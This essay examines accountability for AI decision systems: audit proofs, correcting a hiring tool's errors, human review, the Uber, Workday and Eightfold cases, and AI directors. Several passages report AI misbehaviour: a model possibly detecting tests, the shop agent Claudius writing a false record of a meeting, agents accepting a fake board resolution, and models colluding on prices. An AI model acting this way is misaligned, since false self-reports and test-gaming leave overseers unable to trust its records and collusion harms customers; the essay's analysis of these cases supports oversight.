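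Cryptographic proofs can show that the model in use is the one that was audited. The vendor first publishes a hash of the model. Each time the tool scores an applicant, it also produces a proof that the model with that hash produced this score from this input. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model. If the hash matches that of the model the auditor tested, the vendor can't have used a different model for that decision.

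However, the proof covers only the calculation. Applicant 417's score of 61 would have had a valid proof, because version 4.2 does give 61 to someone with five months' experience. A proof also doesn't help if the model itself can detect tests, since the same model runs in both the test and real use. And a proof can't show that a recruiter opened the file.

Producing such proofs takes much more computing than producing the scores, so the proofs are hard to use with large language models. A method that needs less computing is to have a protected chip sign a statement of which software it ran, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that none of their evidence grades would reveal a breach of the chip's security.

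Even a competent audit can mislead if the vendor uses it as publicity. One New York auditor declared tools had "passed" its standards, even some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm recorded a failure. A vendor claimed its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

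It would help to require auditors who write "passed" to state the criteria, the version audited, the date and the share of missing data alongside it. Employers could still withhold failed audits. If auditors had to enter every audit in a public register before starting it, the register would reveal audits whose results were never published, much as trial registers do for medical trials. An employer could get around the register by having a consultant do the analysis privately first.

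### Cost and trade secrecy

Cost is a serious objection for small employers, but much of an audit has to be done only once per model. If a vendor with 500 customers pays $60,000 to have its model and training data examined, that comes to $120 per customer. Each employer then has to check its own settings and results, which may take an analyst a day or two. New York accepts the vendor's audit in place of the employer's own check, which saves money but loses the information about each employer. If an organisation builds its own tool for a few dozen decisions a year, a full audit would often cost more than it is worth, and reading the files by hand might be better.

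Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because auditors can test a model remotely and show disputed details only to a regulator. Employers and vendors are probably more afraid that an honest audit will become evidence against them. A new Connecticut law partly addresses this fear. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the law takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices instead of bias audits, but lets courts consider anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test. To protect applicants, courts should give little credit for a weak test, or for a good test whose results the employer ignored.

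### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Like AI systems, company accounts are complex, confidential and easy to manipulate, yet outsiders have audited them for more than a century. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must register with an oversight board, which sets standards and inspects their work. A committee of directors from outside management appoints them. They may not sell certain kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and investors can sue them over a careless audit.

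AI auditing mostly lacks these arrangements. New York does not license AI auditors, set requirements for test data or specify a level of statistical significance. Two competent auditors could examine the same hiring tool, choose different data and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. A rejected applicant would also struggle to sue an auditor, because the auditor had made no promise to her.

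Financial audits still fail. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist, although a leading firm had approved its accounts for years. Financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm a balance directly. Someone auditing an AI tool can ask a university to confirm a degree, but can ask only the vendor about most of what happened inside the tool, so independently witnessed logs are especially important.

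Making auditors liable would probably improve AI audits more than any other change, since few audit firms would approve a tool on the basis of random scores if they might have to compensate the people it rejected. But a court can't easily decide whether an auditor was careless until there is an accepted standard of care, so regulators need to set minimum rules for data, access and reporting first.

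## Correcting wrong decisions and holding the organisation responsible

Applicant 417 now knows that the tool read five years of experience as five months. She still has no interview, and the tool will keep misreading scanned résumés until someone fixes it.

### What should follow a finding

Suppose the employer looks further and finds that 120 of the 1,000 applications were scans, and that the tool misread dates on 30 of them. It then has five things to do:

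1. Stop or limit the system. Typed résumés are unaffected, so it may be enough to send every scan to a recruiter. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the employer should stop using the scores.
2. Identify everyone affected. The logs show which earlier hiring rounds used the same version. The vendor has to do the same for its other customers.
3. Reverse the decisions that depended on the error.
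4. Correct the source data and every copy of it.
5. Fix or retrain the model, and test it before using it again.

The third step is awkward when people compete for a fixed number of places. With the right dates, nine of the 30 applicants rank in the top 200 and displace nine others. The displaced applicants already have invitations and did nothing wrong, so the fairest solution is to interview 209 people. If the employer has already filled the job, it can offer the nine wrongly excluded applicants an interview for the next vacancy, or compensation. It should contact all nine itself, because only applicant 417 complained and the other eight don't know anything went wrong. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the errors themselves, and most never replied.

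The General Data Protection Regulation already requires an organisation that corrects personal data to pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a faulty high-risk system to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform deployers. It will also require a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous. Neither law expressly requires an employer to reopen every past decision that relied on the error, so an employer can meet many of these duties and still leave the eight silent applicants rejected.

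### Why correcting a record does not repair the model

The vendor used the same software to read the past applications in its training data. Suppose those data list 400 recruits as having less than a year of similar work, but this is true of only 300, of whom 90 (30%) performed well. The other 100 had over five years' experience that the software misread, and 70 of them (70%) performed well. The model therefore learns that 160 of 400 inexperienced people, or 40%, perform well. The data also correctly list 1,000 recruits as having over five years' experience, of whom 700 performed well.

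| What the vendor does | Success rate the model uses, under one year | Over five years | Value of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Corrects one record and retrains | 39.8% | 70% | 30.2 points |
| Corrects all 100 records but doesn't retrain | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Corrects all 100 records and retrains | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

The model was trained on the old version of the file, so correcting the file does not change the model until the vendor retrains it. Applicant 417's corrected score of 70 therefore still comes from a model that gives experience only three-quarters of the weight it should have. The scores of applicants whose own dates were always right come from the same model. After retraining, the employer should rescore everyone it rejected, including people whose files contained no error.

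Retraining a small scoring model may take minutes, but retraining a large language model can be extremely expensive. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that correcting a record requires retraining only one model. This works well for a few records, but if the 100 errors are scattered at random over 20 parts, almost every part will contain at least one and the vendor will save almost nothing. Keeping each employer's data in its own part would work better, since bad data often comes from a single source.

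### What makes human review real

An applicant who disputes her score usually asks for a person to review it, and that person needs the authority to overturn it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. A recruiter lacks that power in practice if she needs her manager's signature to reject a score but not to accept it.

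The reviewer also needs enough time. Reading 800 rejected job applications at three minutes each takes 40 hours. If the employer allows her only four hours, she has 18 seconds per application.

Access to the evidence matters just as much. A reviewer who sees only "similar work: 5 months" and a score of 61 will find the two consistent and miss the mistake, which is visible only in the original résumé. Michigan's fraud investigators had the same problem because they worked from much the same bad data as the computer.

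People tend to defer to AI recommendations, even biased ones. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't making real hires, so professional recruiters might be more careful.

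Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

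Human reviewers can become less accurate when the AI system helping them is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with the lower-quality AI, apparently because they put in less effort.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault caused a child welfare tool to miscalculate some of its risk scores. Hotline staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family, which may explain why they did better than the people in the experiments.

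An employer can check its reviewers by recording how often they disagree with the tool. A low rate may only mean that the tool is good, so the employer can also mix in rejections that it knows to be wrong. Suppose a recruiter overturns six of 300 real rejections, all correctly, and catches five of 20 planted ones. If she also misses three-quarters of the real errors, there were probably about 24 among the 300, and about 18 people are still wrongly rejected. Twenty test files give only a rough estimate, but it is more informative than a policy requiring human review of every decision. The employer should also compare her reversals between groups, since she may overturn wrong rejections more readily for some kinds of applicant than for others.

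### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest fine so far under the General Data Protection Regulation, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023.

The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the group complained to the French regulator in 2020 and added to its complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

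The decision concerns events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems checked for signs of fraud, such as drivers taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. When the software detected these signs, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

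The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the authority's two findings. Uber broke the ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects, and it did not tell drivers enough about how it made such decisions. CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud and the ratings cases. The second failure makes the first harder to challenge, because drivers who don't know that software closed their account have no reason to ask for human intervention. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had this right.

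Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that it had discontinued the policies years ago and that drivers can now appeal. The European Data Protection Board confirms that the violations have stopped.

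The argument about numbers has some merit, since regulators must consider how many people a breach affected. But the figure of 126 covers only one year's ratings cases and leaves out every driver suspended for suspected fraud. The authority also based the fine on turnover. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, less than half of the 4% maximum.

Good decision records could settle whether humans took part in the permanent deactivations. For each driver, they would show who reviewed the case, when, what that person read and whether they could have rejected the deactivation. A reviewer's name in a log might not be enough. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in some of Uber's fraud deactivations was little more than symbolic.

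Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had made a final decision. Uber is also still contesting the Dutch authority's fines of €10 million from 2023 and €290 million from 2024, which both arose from the same French complaint. The drivers receive none of this money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action to claim compensation.

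### Workday and the agent theory

Uber ran its own system, so the authority knew whom to fine. When an employer buys a hiring tool from a vendor, a rejected applicant may want to sue the vendor, because it designed the model and can change it for every customer.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that in 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The decision let the case continue, but Mobley still has to prove that the software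 did that job and that it discriminated.

In another ruling on 22 June 2026, the judge, Rita Lin, allowed claims under California's discrimination law even from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. She did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday replied that its tools consider only job qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

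The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters decide whom to reject, so in Workday's view a court would have to examine, for each job, whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

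Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. This may be true, but an applicant could hardly have such evidence, because the logs belong to Workday and its customers. If vendors can defeat group claims by pointing to missing records, they have a reason to keep fewer records.

It also has a stronger argument, which is that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features caused the harm, one would expect a difference. But most applications fail at any employer, so a list of rejections can't reveal a modest effect. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. That test would need applicants' ages, which are missing from the data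 the plaintiffs obtained.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the individual claims survive, but few people can afford to bring such a case alone.

### Eightfold and the consumer report theory

The plaintiffs in a second case would not have to prove discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. They allege that Eightfold collects personal data such as social media profiles, location and online activity, and ranks applicants before any human reads their applications. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold also labels people "team player" or "introvert". Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft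 and Chevron among its customers.

The theory relies on the definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A consumer report is information from such an agency that bears on, among other things, someone's character or personal characteristics and helps a client decide on credit, insurance or employment. The plaintiffs argue that a profile with a score fits this definition.

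If the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold would have to meet the same accuracy standard as a credit bureau, show people their files and investigate disputes, normally within 30 days. These duties matter to the plaintiffs, who allege that some of the collected data is inaccurate or incomplete, according to National Law Review. Before rejecting someone because of a report, employers would have to send her a copy and a summary of her rights and then wait a reasonable time, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains. Under those rules, applicant 417 would have seen "5 months" before her rejection and could have corrected it in one email.

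The meaning of accuracy is less clear for the score itself. A date can be wrong, but a label such as "introvert" is closer to an opinion, and a model can predict badly from accurate facts.

Eightfold denies scraping social media. Its April 2026 motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), argued that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves provide for an employer's internal use. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) sides with Eightfold, arguing that responsibility should follow control and that legislatures can write new rules for new systems. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance closer to the plaintiffs' position, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. In the second half of 2026, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in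 2026* (2026) still described the case as a test of the theory.

Whether the Act covers a vendor probably depends largely on where its data came from. A vendor that only scores the résumés an employer sends it is like a tool the employer rents. One that adds facts from elsewhere and carries them from one employer to the next does what credit bureaus did in 1970, and applicants have the same need to see and correct their files. The word "evaluates" could bring even a vendor that only scores résumés within the Act, so Eightfold's customers also have reason to follow the case closely.

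### What each remedy achieves

| Remedy | What the affected person gets | What it changes in the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the decision | The interview, benefit or account | Little, unless someone also fixes the cause |
| Fine | Nothing directly | Breaking the rules costs more |
| Damages | Money, often years later | The cost rises with the number of people harmed |
| Order to delete a model | No new decision, but the model can't score her again | It loses what it gained from bad data and has to rebuild |
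| Loss of the right to use a system | Protection from a repeat | It has to decide in some other way |

Large fines get managers' attention, but they can be slow to take effect. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the General Data Protection Regulation had been annulled in court or was still being contested.

Damages are the only remedy in the table that compensates people for what they lost in the meantime, but claimants have to prove their case, and a rejected applicant can seldom show that she would have got the job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations without proof of loss. For a million applicants, the total would be $100 million to $1 billion, which would change a vendor's behaviour even though each applicant received very little. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability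 for AI*, argues that successful lawsuits over AI can also be warning signs that oblige directors to supervise its use more closely.

The US Federal Trade Commission combined the last two remedies against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or accused some of them. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. This protected future customers far more than a modest fine would have, but the order provided no compensation for customers staff had already accused.

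Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a regulator orders the hiring vendor to delete version 4.2, nobody can rerun applicant 417's case or find the other people that version assessed wrongly once the vendor deletes it. The order should require the vendor to deposit a sealed copy with the court or an auditor first, and to delete that copy only when the affected people can no longer bring claims.

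## Applying the duties to AI that manages a company or sits on its board

The hiring tool is used to answer one narrow question about each of 1,000 people. Companies also use AI for one-off decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor or close a plant. Laws on automated decisions rarely cover such decisions, but the directors who make them already owe duties to their company, including a duty to be properly informed.

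### From board papers to a seat on the board

Most AI in boardrooms assists human directors. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors mainly use it to summarise papers and tidy up minutes, though at one company a director asks it to argue against every proposed acquisition. In a survey by Board Intelligence, which builds AI software for boards, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

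In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given a program called VITAL a vote on its board. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies, such as their funding and clinical trials. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director, and a partner later explained that the firm treated it as an observer. But the human directors had agreed not to invest without VITAL's support, which gave it a veto in practice.

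Later appointments vary just as much. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named a program as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, IHC, made one a non-voting board observer. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its AI board member, SKAI, voting rights in 2025. Birchall reports that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

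An AI's formal title is a poor guide to its influence. An observer whose objections always stop a deal has more power than a voting member whom the others always outvote. So the records should show how often the humans departed from the AI's advice, as they should show how often the recruiter departed from the hiring tool's advice.

### Agents that run shops

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

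The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius priced metal cubes without researching their cost and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but began offering them again within days.

Its notes were unreliable too. After claiming that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, Claudius recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. An auditor who had only the notes would have found a tidy but false explanation of the episode.

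Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts these required procedures among the most effective changes.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive and helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

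The agents also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive. Wall Street Journal journalists later tested the set-up in their newsroom, where Claudius gave away nearly all its stock. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, and both agents accepted a fake board resolution without question.

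Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna started with $100,000 and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reassess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna handled the case worse than a competent human manager would have because it was slower to dismiss the worker, not because it was harsher.

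Mona, the agent that runs a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). On most days the café makes fewer than ten sales, and on many days the cost of running the model matches or exceeds the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers by itself (Fortune, 2026). If no human took part in the rejections, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law probably applied to them. A café with a handful of staff can therefore owe much the same duties as the fictional employer.

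These experiments are all small, and the companies behind them report most of the results. They also tested older models, and newer ones do better. In an August 2026 simulation of competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But the models also began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), and one proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. Human managers who fixed prices like this could face prosecution, so higher profits are weak evidence that an agent is fit to manage.

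### What Delaware has drafted

Delaware was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), so changes to its company law matter well beyond the state. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a bill that would let an AI agent manage a company. The legislature has not passed the bill, which Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects to be introduced in 2027.

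The draft text, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create "artificial intelligence companies" within a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which a committee can exempt participants from specified rules. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24. The companies could not run banks, and they could test their business only with other organisations, not with individual consumers. Each would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware business, and an AI agent as its manager. Several clauses bear on the two duties:

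- The manager must document every action in a signed record, and the owner cannot waive this.
- Participants must keep their business records on the test, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after they leave the programme. A state official can inspect the records on request.
- The company's operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training.
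- The law presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
- The owner owes the company duties of loyalty and care. An owner who keeps the company adequately capitalised is generally not liable for what it does, with exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

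The record-keeping clause is broader than the EU's logging rule in that it covers everything the agent received. But the record of an action need not include the agent's reasons or the options it rejected. The agent also writes its own record, and Claudius's imaginary meeting shows why someone else should hold a second copy of the evidence. The public cannot see the records that participants give the state. The draft requires no outside audit and places no duties on the agent's developer. Fasken describes a requirement to encode limits on the agent's activities before deployment, but the June draft contains no such rule.

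Supporters of the bill, in an opinion article in Fortune (2026), argue that a legal form makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives injured people a defined entity to sue for damages. But injured people can already sue an ordinary company that uses AI, and critics cited by Fasken call the new form a "solution in search of a problem". By contrast, a Missouri House of Representatives bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would, as introduced, bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company.

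### What directors already have to know

Courts have dealt with badly informed directors for decades. In 1980 the board of Trans Union, a US railcar-leasing company, approved its sale for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested the price based on whether a buyer could repay the loans used for the purchase, not on what the company was worth. The directors heard a 20-minute talk, saw no valuation and did not read the merger agreement.

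Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them before they make a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found a company's directors grossly negligent for approving its sale without doing so, even though the price was $55 a share and the shares had been trading below $40. The directors argued that they had relied on their chief executive, but the court found that he was poorly informed too. The next year Delaware let companies exempt their directors from damages for such carelessness, so the duty remains but directors seldom pay damages for breaching it.

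The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) concerned the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group whose 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on their managers and a leading audit firm, and in their defence they pointed to the volume of their board papers. The judge held that each director had to read and understand the accounts, and that a board can control how much information it receives.

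The law lets directors rely on others, within limits. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Australian law presumes that relying on such people is reasonable if the director acted in good faith and assessed the information independently. Neither rule clearly covers a report from an AI, because legislators wrote both with people in mind.

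An AI might summarise 900 pages of board papers in ten and leave out the note that shows when a debt falls due. A director who read only those ten pages would have a weak defence after *Healey*. She could reasonably use the summary to decide what to read first, but she would still need to read the accounts.

An AI director could easily read all 900 pages. The failure in *Van Gorkom* is harder to prevent, because nobody can tell from the board papers what the chief executive left out.

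### Managers decide what an AI director sees

Directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise. The fictional employer's board asks an AI director whether to close a plant with 600 workers. The head of operations, whose bonus depends on eliminating loss-making sites, supplies the figures in the second column.

| Yearly figures, $ million | As supplied | What changes if the plant closes |
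|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 50 disappears |
| The plant's own costs | 44 | 44 disappears |
| Its share of head-office costs | 9 | 9 remains |
| Result | Loss of 3 | Company's yearly profit falls by 6 |

Every figure he supplied is accurate, but he left out that the company will still have to pay for its head office. A human director might know this from experience, or hear it from the plant's manager during a visit. A capable AI might also ask about it, but it can check the answer only through the people and systems the company has connected it to.

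Managers could also practise persuading an AI director. Birchall reports that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. A replica only roughly imitates a human director, but if the AI director runs on a model that anyone can rent, a manager can try 50 versions of a proposal on the same model and submit the one it rates highest.

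The AI director therefore needs information that does not pass through the managers it supervises:

- It can read the accounts, orders and complaints directly, but cannot change them.
- Employees and the company's auditor can send it information without a manager's approval.
- For each important claim, it records the source and whether anyone independent has confirmed it.
- It keeps a list of missing information, as the hiring tool should.

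Giving an AI director broad access to company information is risky, because anyone who breaks into its account also gets the company's secrets. The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li addresses confidentiality, among other concerns, in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), a proposal for AI directors. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026), Li also wants careful, impartial coders and data from a wide range of sources.

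Li suggests training such systems on past decision-making scenarios. Those decisions would need checking first, because a model trained on records of what boards chose could learn to approve whatever the chief executive proposes, as boards usually do.

Delaware's presumption of knowledge would also change the duty. A human director may have a fair excuse for missing one warning among 40,000 emails, but an AI company whose agent had those emails would find it hard to plead ignorance. Luna had its attendance policy in memory, so under a rule like Delaware's the law would presume that it knew the policy. But an owner may be able to limit what the company "knows" by giving the agent less to read, so the duty to seek out information is still necessary. The nearest thing to it in the draft is the owner's general duty of care.

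### Auditing a decision that has no correct answer

An auditor can check a job applicant's recorded experience against her résumé, but there is no similar record for checking whether closing a plant was the right decision. If profits rise after the closure, they might have risen more with the plant open. A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad either, since a plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten.

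Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, judges do not ask whether the decision was wise. An audit of an AI director can likewise focus on how it reached its recommendation.

| Part of the process | What the auditor looks for | A bad sign |
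|---|---|---|
| Information considered | Every document the AI used, and who supplied it | All the cost figures came from the head of operations |
| Options rejected | Estimates for selling the plant, cutting shifts or investing in it | The AI compared only closure and doing nothing |
| Conflicts of interest | Managers' bonuses, the vendor's other clients, who wrote the instructions | The vendor also works for a company that wants the site |
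| Reasons | The facts on which the recommendation depended | The recommendation stays the same when those facts change |
| Human decision | What the directors asked and changed | They approved the closure in four minutes |

The auditor can also rerun the deliberation, which is impossible with human directors. If the AI recommends closure in 19 of 20 runs with the original papers, but in only 4 of 20 once the auditor adds a note that head-office costs will continue, then leaving out that fact probably determined the original recommendation. If the AI gave falling demand as its main reason, but still recommends closure in 18 of 20 runs when the auditor changes the papers to show rising demand, then falling demand was not the main reason.

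As with the hiring tool, the model's own explanation cannot replace such tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report on a simulated business, concludes that misbehaving models find ways to rationalise what they do, though this is the company's interpretation of what the models wrote.

Reruns show how sensitive a recommendation is to the information, but not whether the recommendation is wise. All 20 answers may be identical and contain the same mistake.

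The auditor can still check some parts of the decision against what happens. If the AI predicted redundancy costs of $20 million and the loss of one customer in five, the auditor can compare those figures with the actual ones after a year. Over many decisions, the auditor can also check whether the AI's confidence was justified. If it gave 40 predictions a 70% chance each, about 28 should come true. A board makes few large decisions a year, so the auditor can do this second check sooner if the AI also makes predictions about smaller matters.

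Companies may resist keeping such detailed records. Board minutes are usually short, partly because claimants can use them in court, whereas an AI's full record would include every warning it considered and dismissed. But a general description is a poor substitute, because nobody can use it to establish who made a particular decision. For example, when someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's at the San Francisco shop, the AI replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly "without human input", and gave examples.

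The legal scholars Maria Lillà Montagnani and Maria Lucia Passador have examined how courts' deference to directors should apply when directors use AI. One reason for deference is that judges are not business experts and already know how the decision turned out, which is also true when they review an AI's decision. Another is that directors who feared damages for every failure would avoid worthwhile risks. That reason is weaker for an AI, which has no savings to lose. Since a court could also have an AI's decision rerun, it makes sense to defer to human directors who questioned the AI properly, but not to the AI's output itself.

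### Should an AI have a vote?

Florian Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) starts from the premise that corporate law was made for humans. Many countries require directors to be natural persons, but that requirement would be easier to change than the rules on loyalty and liability. Loyalty duties are designed for directors who might be tempted to favour themselves, and liability relies on directors wanting to avoid paying. If an AI became a director with no other change in the law, those rules would formally apply to it but have little effect.

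Li thinks the law can adapt. In Heminway's summary of the proposal, AI systems would make up a minority of a board's independent directors, in a role between a human fiduciary and a tool. Li hopes this would reduce familiar problems, such as directors whose independence is doubtful. Legislation would set a minimum number of human directors, fix the AI's term and voting rights, and let shareholders sue it. Heminway is not persuaded to recommend an AI colleague to the boards she serves on or advises. But she points out that directors already rely on public AI tools not customised for board work, and asks how different that is from having an AI colleague.

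An AI's lack of friendship with the chief executive does not make it independent if management chooses the vendor, writes the instructions and can replace the model. The AI then depends on management much as a New York bias auditor depends on the company that pays it. For the AI to be independent, the board's human independent directors would have to control those three decisions.

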